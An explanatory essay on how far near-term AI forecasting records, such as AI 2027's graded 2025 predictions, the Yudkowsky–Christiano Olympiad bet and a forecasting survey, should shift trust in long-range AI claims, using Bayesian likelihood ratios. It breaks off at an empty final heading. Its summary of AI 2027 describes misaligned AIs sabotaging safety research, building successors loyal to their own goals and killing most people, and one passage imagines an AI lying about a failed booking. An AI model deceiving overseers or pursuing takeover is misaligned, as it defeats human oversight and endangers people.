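# Whether near-term AI forecasting records should change trust in long-range AI claims

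## The forecasts and the people behind them

People who make claims about the far future of artificial intelligence (AI) usually make claims about its near future too, and those can be checked first. A well-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and end up with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Its opening chapters covered 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both co-wrote the scenario, graded those chapters in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65% of the forecast pace (nearer 75% by a July update) and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule.

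That is a decent result for a forecast about AI. Whether a reader should now believe the forecast's claims about superintelligence depends on which of those claims is meant, and on what people who reject them expected of 2025.

### Two accounts from April 2025

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the small group that produced the scenario. Eli Lifland is a superforecaster (a generalist with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions) and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen came from AI policy, Romeo Dean handled the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

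AI 2027 begins in mid-2025, when AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, look impressive in demonstrations but make mistakes in practice. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds the biggest datacentres yet, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. Lifland retold the rest in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from 2026. Until the end of 2026, AI mainly gets better at coding, and by early 2026 it has made progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. In early 2027 coding is close to fully automatic, and China steals OpenBrain's model. More capable AI then speeds up AI research, which produces even more capable AI, and superintelligence arrives about a year after coding is automated.

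Along the way the AIs become misaligned, meaning they acquire goals their developers did not intend. Staff notice warning signs, including what looks like sabotage of safety research, and somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down, and the story has a different ending for each choice. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues, the AIs build successors loyal to the AIs' own goals, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the company uses its lead of a few months to develop a safer way of building AI, and succeeds. Lifland said the team had tried to write a good ending that did not require solving alignment in two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable.

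Twelve days after AI 2027 appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University describe a very different future. The timing was a coincidence. Despite the title, they expect AI to change a great deal, as electricity and the internet did, but over decades. They argue that this change happens in four stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models; innovation turns methods into products; in adoption, people and firms decide to use the products; and in diffusion, organisations, laws and norms change to fit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand real-world driving, which supplied the data for the next improvement.

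The later stages also slow the earlier ones. In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argued that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption slows innovation. He and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They recount in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that when the AI 2027 team asked them what 2027 would look like, they replied that it would look pretty much like 2025.

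*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the Princeton essay, contrasts two accounts of where the decisive feedback happens. In one, superintelligence develops in a research lab, in relative isolation. In the other, every advance has to pass through messy use in the world. Kokotajlo's group relied on this contrast in its reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The adopters who matter most in their story are the AI labs, the government and the military, so a hospital that takes twenty years to buy new software would not delay an AI lab that uses its own model the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI builds better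 AI. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) had moved that condition into the main statement of the framework, saying that it holds unless and until some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, intervenes.

### The older argument over takeoff

Before 2025, AI safety had another pair of camps, which disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about it for years with Paul Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI. Yudkowsky expected an abrupt takeoff, with one system pulling far ahead before the economy showed much sign of it. Christiano replied that slightly worse AI always comes before better AI, and will already be changing the world. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he put the "slow"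 view in measurable form, predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At 3% annual growth a doubling takes about 23 years, so even this slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

These camps don't line up with the ones from 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they expected automated AI research to increase gradually, with no single discontinuous moment. The AI 2027 team replied that they agreed, since the curves in their own model are continuous, though very steep. They therefore side with Christiano on continuity, but by his economic measure their scenario would probably count as a fast takeoff, because the explosive growth arrives before any four-year doubling is complete.

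Christiano's "slow" label does not mean he agrees with the Princeton critics of AI 2027. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. A smooth capability curve is, if anything, evidence against the abrupt jump Yudkowsky described. It does little to settle the argument between AI 2027 and its Princeton critics, because both sides expected smooth progress. They disagree about how steep the curve will get and how rising capabilities will affect the wider world.

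### Which long-range claims are at stake

The forecasts address at least four questions: when superintelligence will arrive, how fast the takeoff will be, whether AI will turn out misaligned and cause a catastrophe, and how quickly the rest of society will adopt AI. People combine answers to these questions in many ways. In the same interview, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year nearer 10% than 1%, well below the chance he gave to superintelligence itself. In a debate for Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people.

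It is also possible to accept one part of the slow-diffusion view and not another. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but not the view's reassurance about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, grant that these are different arguments. Unlike an attacker, a firm has to reorganise before it gains much from AI.

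Any one result is therefore evidence about only some claims. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is evidence about how capable AI is, and perhaps about how soon it could do research unaided, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI will share human goals or whether insurers will rewrite their procedures. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, also distinguishes the direction of change from its speed and scale. Williams thinks the strongest sceptical arguments apply only to speed and scale, so someone can be right about where AI is heading and badly wrong about the timetable.

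Still, the claims are not fully independent. Lifland pointed out on AXRP that if automated coding arrived early, that would suggest it needed less computing power and fewer new ideas than many supposed. Progress from there to superintelligence would then probably require less too, so Lifland treats the arrival date as some evidence about the speed of takeoff.

### Credences, scenarios and dates

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, such as Erdil's 20%. A forecast resolves when events settle it, which requires a date and a test both sides would accept. Both camps have made predictions that fall short of this. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, but gave no deadline or threshold for "meaningfully". The 1.5-fold speed-up in AI 2027 has a number and a date, but most of the data needed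 to check it is internal to AI companies.

AI 2027 is also a scenario, which follows one path through the possible outcomes, whereas a probability forecast assigns probabilities to all of them. Lifland described the aim as making the story as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and many of the details were individually unlikely. Picking the most likely event at every step would not have fixed this, because the story would have been too calm. If some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any given month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three.

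The Princeton authors gave no probabilities either. They wrote that they had not tried to, and that they were describing what they saw as the median outcome. Anyone scoring the two documents against each other therefore has to supply many of the numbers themselves.

The title of AI 2027 has caused a more specific confusion. The median date is the one by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, and the mode is the single most likely year. When the probability has a long tail into later years, the two can sit well apart, as in this invented example:

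| Arrival of superintelligence | Credence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 20% | 24% |
| 2028 | 15% | 39% |
| 2029 | 9% | 48% |
| 2030 | 7% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | 100% |

The forecast's mode is 2027 and its median is 2030. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for arrival while expecting that it probably won't happen by the end of that year, at odds of about three to one against.

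The real authors were in a similar position. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and because moving everything would have been annoying. The others had later medians, with Lifland's around 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events going that fast or faster. Their dates have moved since. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues again expected fully automated AI research in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

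### Two ways a record can matter

If an AI system passes a test in the month a forecaster predicted, a reader might learn something about AI or about the forecaster.

A result tells us just as much about AI whoever predicted it. It bears on a long-range claim if the same mechanism drives both, and in AI 2027 that connection is loose in places. The team's timelines model extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A separate model then estimated how quickly automated coders would lead to superintelligence. An accurate time horizon forecast supports the extrapolation but leaves the strength of the later feedback loop mostly untested.

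Even the extrapolation depends heavily on judgement. The original model assigned a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling comes faster than the last, and 10% to something slower. Lifland has since raised the probability of superexponential growth to about 90%, partly on the intuition that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. Lifland acknowledged that this belief is not very sensitive to the data so far, and gave the fit to past data only some weight. But if the data could hardly have counted against the belief, a good fit does little to confirm it.

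Narayanan and Kapoor likewise separate their long-range view from near-term capability results. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them warmed to the normal-technology view, and Narayanan and Kapoor told them this was a mistake. Their timelines are slow because adoption is slow, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. By that reasoning, capability results are almost no evidence for or against their central claim, and testing it requires evidence about how people and organisations use AI.

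When people can't check a forecast's reasoning themselves, they fall back on the forecaster's track record. The more of the argument they can inspect, the less the forecaster's name should matter. Kokotajlo has an unusually good claim to trust on this basis. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo foresaw models reasoning in written steps, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander opened the introduction to AI 2027 with that essay, and the team listed "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the new scenario.

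Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, however, were more accurate about technology than about social effects. Alexander noted that a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda never came. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that those about social effects mostly did not even get the direction right, and that Kokotajlo conceded this. So he has earned trust mainly about what AI companies will manage to build. The race ending also depends on governments reacting in a particular way and on AIs having particular goals. Lifland recalls that he and his coauthors gave the specific goals they wrote into the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

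## How much one hit or miss should change a belief

How much trust a correct prediction earns depends on how surprising it was to people who think differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. It is simplest in odds, where a credence of 75% becomes 3 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a reader's odds on one view against another before a result comes in, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the first view is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

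Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI companies will spend more on datacentres next year, a rival gives 85%, and spending rises. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so a reader who began at even odds should now favour the first forecaster by 51% to 49%. If the rival had given only 30%, the ratio would have been 3, and the reader should have favoured the first forecaster by 75% to 25%. The first forecaster made the same prediction in both cases, so the value of a hit depends on how much less likely the rival thought the outcome was.

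A reader's updated belief also depends on their starting belief. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises one reader's belief from 50% to 67%, another's from 10% to 18%, and a third's from 1% to about 2%. The third reader can accept that the result was evidence for the view and still think it is almost certainly wrong.

Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, recommends using logarithms to get a feel for the strength of evidence. A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and a ratio of 1,024 is ten bits. Moving someone from 1% to 50% takes between six and seven bits.

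### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano were looking for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and they chose whether an AI would win gold by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a probability of under 8% for Christiano and over 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano later treated the figures as exactly 8% and 16%.

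Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit. If the 2025 contest passed without an AI gold, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84 = 1.095 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. A reader who had trusted the two men equally would end at 67% for Yudkowsky in the first case and 52% for Christiano in the second.

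Both men thought gold unlikely, so if it happened, both would score a miss in a simple count of hits and misses. Under a score based on probabilities, Yudkowsky would gain on Christiano because he thought gold more likely. One commenter on the post, who gave gold a 30% chance, would gain almost two bits on Christiano and almost one on Yudkowsky. Christiano, at 8%, would gain on the superforecasters of the time, who thought gold even less likely.

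Both men expected the result that would teach an onlooker almost nothing. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was right, his average gain from the bet was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about a twentieth of a bit. Christiano said he would have loved a question on which his odds were closer to 50–50 and Yudkowsky had the more contrarian view.

### What Christiano expected to learn

The one bit was about whose forecasts to trust. Christiano also stated in advance how gold would change his beliefs about AI itself. His credence in transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his credence in a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2, and the second implies a ratio of about 2.3. So he thought gold was about twice as likely if transformative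 AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't.

If a gold would raise a credence, the lack of one must lower it, or the original credence was wrong. Christiano gave gold an 8% chance, so his 25% credence had to equal 8% of 40%, his credence after a gold, plus 92% of his credence without one. That makes his credence without a gold just under 24%. The same calculation for hard takeoff gives about 28%. By his own numbers, a gold should have raised his credence by 15 or 20 percentage points, and no gold should have lowered it by one or two.

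Christiano treated AI results in a school maths contest as evidence about takeoff. He reasoned that a gold by 2025 would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than slow, smooth scaling does. If progress depends on when somebody makes a serious attempt, a neglected ability can improve suddenly.

Still, Christiano thought the question was a poor test of most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. It mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result would not bear on any deep disagreement about intelligence. It could not test his habit of extrapolating trends, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He expects continuous progress in crowded fields, but few people had put money into theorem proving. And because theorem proving has little economic value, the result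 would not test his expectation that people will invest heavily in valuable uses of AI before the really drastic changes begin.

Christiano believed that many other questions would bear on these issues, but he and Yudkowsky could not find one they disagreed on. They also looked for an outcome Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Christiano could make a surprising prediction too, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky had suggested three outcomes that seemed to him more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and a doubling of the world economy within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first at all, or the second until after the dangerous period. He was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly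 win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, when the winnings would be of little use.

### Is one bet worth a whole bit?

Christiano's post originally said that if he and Yudkowsky had started with equal weight, an AI winning Olympiad gold should leave Yudkowsky with twice Christiano's weight. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the Olympiad question. The commenter would shift the relative weights by about 1.05x if Yudkowsky won and 1.005x if Christiano did. The commenter also wanted the shift to depend on when AI won gold as well as whether it did, with a larger shift for a gold in 2022 than for one in 2025.

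In reply, Christiano explained where the factor of 2 came from. A reader gets it by averaging the two men's probabilities and adjusting each man's weight according to how his forecasts turn out. The result is the same if the two men bet their credibility against each other like money, as another commenter had shown with play money. Each man starts with 1,000, and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37, at odds of 9 to 1. If there is a gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 and Christiano has 667, a ratio of two to one. If there is no gold, Christiano is slightly ahead, with 1,037 against 963.

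But Christiano accepted that a reader might reasonably change their beliefs by less than a factor of 2. What people already know about the two men overlaps with what the bet would show. The bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas readers want to know whose model of the world is right. Neither man had careful views on the matter. Christiano agreed that the factor of 2 was unreasonable as advice to readers and moved it to a footnote.

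How much the gold result should shift belief between the two worldviews depends on the ratio of its probabilities under each, and the two men's written forecasts are a rough guide to that ratio. Someone who had properly worked out the implications of both worldviews might have arrived at 12.3% and 11.7%. Those figures are invented, but their ratio is the commenter's 1.05, which moves a reader from 50% to 51%. About fourteen independent results of this size, all in the same direction, would add up to one bit of evidence.

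Christiano's estimates were rough. In a long comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, he recalled that his first snap judgement had put gold by 2025 totally out of reach. He then said under 4%, and went up to 8% after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. These changes all came within a week, during which he saw no progress in AI. Had the bet gone ahead at 4%, a gold would have earned Yudkowsky two bits of credit instead of one, and the extra bit would have come from Christiano not having looked at the past problems and cutoffs.

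Christiano thought this was a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are (he had been at the Olympiad in 2008). Yudkowsky had also picked the point on which the two disagreed most, so he was likely to find one of Christiano's worse estimates. But Christiano also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so a forecaster who expected faster progress does deserve some credit. The right figure for how much this should change whose picture of takeoff to believe seems much closer to 1.05 than to 2.

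### The result in July 2025

Shortly before the 2025 contest, traders on the Manifold market gave an AI a 45% chance of winning gold. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported the same score for a Google DeepMind model in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers. OpenAI had not officially entered, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) noted, so three former medallists marked its answers. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Christiano confirmed the outcome, and the Manifold market resolved to yes.

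Yudkowsky therefore won, but neither model solved problem 6, the hardest. Christiano had separately given AI a less than 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the contests up to 2025. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, considered the bet's result less than clear cut because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problems. Christiano had written in 2022 that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems, he would change his mind in the same direction but somewhat less. By his own rule, the medal should have taken his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to something below 40%.

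Some details were more informative than the medal. Christiano had thought a traditional theorem prover might win gold in a year with a low cutoff by solving geometry and other mechanical problems. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard combinatorics, the maths of counting and arrangement. He had not expected general language models to win gold, but the problem they failed was hard combinatorics, which was consistent with his view.

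Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that nobody should have learned much from the medal. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were all rated 25 or less, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The one they missed, Problem 6, was rated 50, or "brutal", and only two other Olympiad problems since 2000 had been as hard. The result therefore placed the limit of AI's ability somewhere between medium and brutal problems, a range too wide to rule out much.

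Earlier systems had already solved problems in that range. Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes formal proofs, solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad, though it took days and needed people to translate the problems. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because each model had only one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

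The medal cutoff is a poor measure of AI, as Epoch AI pointed out before the contest, because it depends on how the human contestants score and because humans and machines find different things hard. In three of the previous ten years, four solved problems were enough for gold, and in the others it took five. Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, nearly all of it from cases in which the medal would show nothing new. It gave only a 5% chance that a general language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or produce a really creative proof, but both models solved problem 3. Epoch AI explains this by saying that problem 3 was unusually easy that year. The ratings support that, and over 15% of the contestants solved the problem, the highest share for any third problem in ten years. However, Epoch AI offered this explanation only after the contest.

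Epoch AI and Christiano's one bit answer different questions. Epoch AI asked what the medal added for someone who had followed AI mathematics up to June 2025. The bet was about what someone in early 2022 should have expected, and most of the news since then came before the medal. Mowshowitz quotes a series of forecasts whose median date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. A reader who had revised their forecast at each of those steps had little left to revise when the medal came. Giving the medal full weight on top of the earlier results would count much of the same evidence twice.

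### When ten hits are nearly one

Likelihood ratios should be multiplied only when the results are independent, meaning that on either view, learning one result does not change the odds of the next. Many predictions about AI don't meet this condition. For example, datacentre spending, the size of training runs and scores on coding tests all tend to rise if investment keeps growing and stall if it doesn't.

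An invented example shows how large the error can be. One view gives an 80% chance that investment keeps growing, its rival gives 40%, and they agree about everything else. Each of ten predictions has a 90% chance of coming true if investment grows and a 20% chance if it stops. The first view therefore gives any single prediction a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% chance, and the second gives it 48%. One hit has a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.48, or about 1.58, in favor of the first view.

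| Hits, with no misses | Ratios multiplied as if independent | Correct ratio | Credence from even odds, multiplied | Credence from even odds, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 2.51 | 1.89 | 71% | 65% |
| 3 | 3.97 | 1.97 | 80% | 66% |
| 10 | 99 | 2.00 | 99% | 67% |

Ten hits leave almost no doubt that investment kept growing. But one view gave that growth an 80% chance and the other gave it 40%, so no number of hits can push the likelihood ratio above 2. A reader who multiplies the ratios from all ten hits will be 99% sure of a view they should be only 67% sure of.

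The weight of each new result depends on how probable it was on each view, given all the results before it. It is a mistake to keep using the second view's original odds, because someone who holds that view also learns from the first hit and should now think it more likely that investment is growing. Their probability for the next prediction rises from 48% to 72.5%, while the probability on the first view rises from 76% to 86%. The second hit therefore favors the first view by a ratio of only 1.19, and the third by about 1.05.

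Treating misses as independent is misleading in the same way. If all ten predictions failed, multiplying their ratios would favor the second view by almost 2,300 to 1. The correct ratio is 3 to 1, because the ten failures show only that investment stopped, which had a 60% chance under the second view and a 20% chance under the first.

The 2025 Olympiad results were not independent of each other. Models from Google, OpenAI and a smaller company, Harmonic, took the same paper and solved the same five problems. Someone who had bet on each company separately would have won three times, but the unusual mix of problems helped all three. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI with a perfect score in July 2026. That was new evidence about the hardest problems, which the 2025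 models had failed. It was much weaker evidence for deciding between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because both would have expected further progress after the 2025 gold medals.

Christiano had wanted more bets, since one bet at a time changes opinions slowly. While negotiating with Yudkowsky, he calculated that if he gave each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12%, and none happened, the evidence would favor his view by a factor of 2. This is correct if the events are unrelated, since (0.96/0.88)^8 is about 2.0. Eight bets on mathematics contests would have been weaker evidence, because one improvement in how companies train their models could have decided all of them.

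## Predictions that both camps made

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a near-term question they disagreed about, and AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology* later presented the same difficulty. In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, attended a workshop on automated AI research at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Over two days, they and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, looked for near-term points on which the two sides strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

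Carlini then drafted an essay with Larsen, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It sets out what all six expected of the next few years, although they still disagreed sharply about the long run.

If both camps give a prediction a 90% chance and it comes true, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, however remarkable the event. The same result favors each camp by a factor of 4.5 over a forecaster who gave the prediction a 20% chance.

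### What the six authors expected

Both camps thought AI would soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. They considered it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would do this on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They said the same of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles.

They also expected AI to go on failing at things people find easy. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A system can do well on average and still have a far worse worst case than any person. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but won't send a customer to London by accident, while an AI might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then lie about it.

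The essay's other forecasts concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. The essay predicts that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. It also predicts that in early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

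Many of these predictions are hard to score because a word like "possible" could mean 20% or 80%. Six people said only that they wouldn't be surprised if AI failed at booking flights in 2029, so flawless booking that year wouldn't contradict them. A forecast compatible with every outcome has a likelihood ratio of 1 against any rival, so nobody should gain or lose credit for it.

The two camps agreed more about benchmark scores than about what the scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of the abilities they are supposed to test, so a system could be superhuman at fixing the bugs in a coding benchmark and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 accepts a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of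 how close AI research is to being automated.

The saturation forecast is already coming true on some benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by exploring it. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and a much higher score with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

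Someone who thought in 2025 that these puzzles would defeat language models for a decade should now trust that opinion less. But the result doesn't favor AI 2027 over Narayanan and Kapoor, who also thought it could happen. According to R&D World, ARC Prize cautioned that saturating the benchmark does not prove AGI, because its environments are bounded and predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar point about benchmarks in general.

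### Why the views agree at first

CSET's own account of the workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the agreement. It sorts the participants with strong opinions into two groups. One expected AI to automate more and more of AI research until capabilities far exceeded human ones. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Both groups could accept that AI companies were already using their own models to build better ones, and most participants expected this to increase.

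Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, shows how long such views can overlap. Under this law, the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does a fifth of the work of AI research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the work takes 80% as long, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast.

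Suppose one forecaster thinks automation will reach 99% of the work, making research 100 times as fast, and another thinks it will stop at 60%, making research 2.5 times as fast. They could give identical forecasts until automation reaches 60%, so a measured speed-up of 1.25 or 2 would not be evidence for either view over the other. Toner and colleagues point out that a bottleneck nobody has seen yet may not exist, or may not have started to matter.

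They also found that each group could explain away awkward results. When models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, a believer in slow progress might cite this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while a believer in fast progress could blame the software tools and expect rapid improvement once those got better. When AI automates more tasks, the believer in slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that AI is now closer to the next obstacle.

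These replies may be correct, but needing them should count somewhat against the view they defend. If a forecaster needs a new explanation after a result, the result was probably less likely on the forecaster's view than on a view that predicted it. But neither side wrote down how much less likely. Some of the six are still looking for measurements on which their predictions would differ.

### A survey of 421 forecasters

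AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that collected numerical predictions for 2025 from 421 people. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI analysed the answers after the year ended. The table gives the median forecast for the end of 2025 on each of five benchmarks, with the best score that respondents saw when the survey opened.

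| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

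The medians on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points and somewhat overestimated the SWE-bench score. Part of the Cybench error arose because the survey's organisers gave 35% as the best score, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model.

The near-perfect FrontierMath median was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. People who answered before the announcement had a median about 30 points too low, and people who answered afterwards had one about 10 points too high. The combined median was within a point of the result.

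Survey respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half expected this by 2030. Epoch AI compared their benchmark forecasts with those of everyone who expected it later, using a score on which higher is better. The group with shorter timelines averaged −0.014 and the other group +0.059. This gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores on the leaderboard, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

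People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to predict higher scores on these benchmarks, but their forecasts were no more accurate. A reader therefore learns almost nothing from the benchmarks about which group to trust on longer timelines.

According to Epoch AI, a person with long timelines can still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly if they doubt that the scores are good evidence of progress towards AI that can do people's jobs. This is a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who had argued publicly that it was several decades away. Both could correctly forecast the same SWE-bench score and have no reason to bring their timelines closer together. Testing which of them is right would require finding out what an AI with a high score can do at work.

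The survey is a weaker test of AI 2027 against the Princeton view than the comparison may suggest. About 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so most of the "longer" group had timelines in the 2030s, which Narayanan and Kapoor would consider very short. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The two groups that scored equally were mostly people who expected enormous change soon and people who expected it slightly later, so the result doesn't show how well real sceptics would have done.

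### Easy predictions

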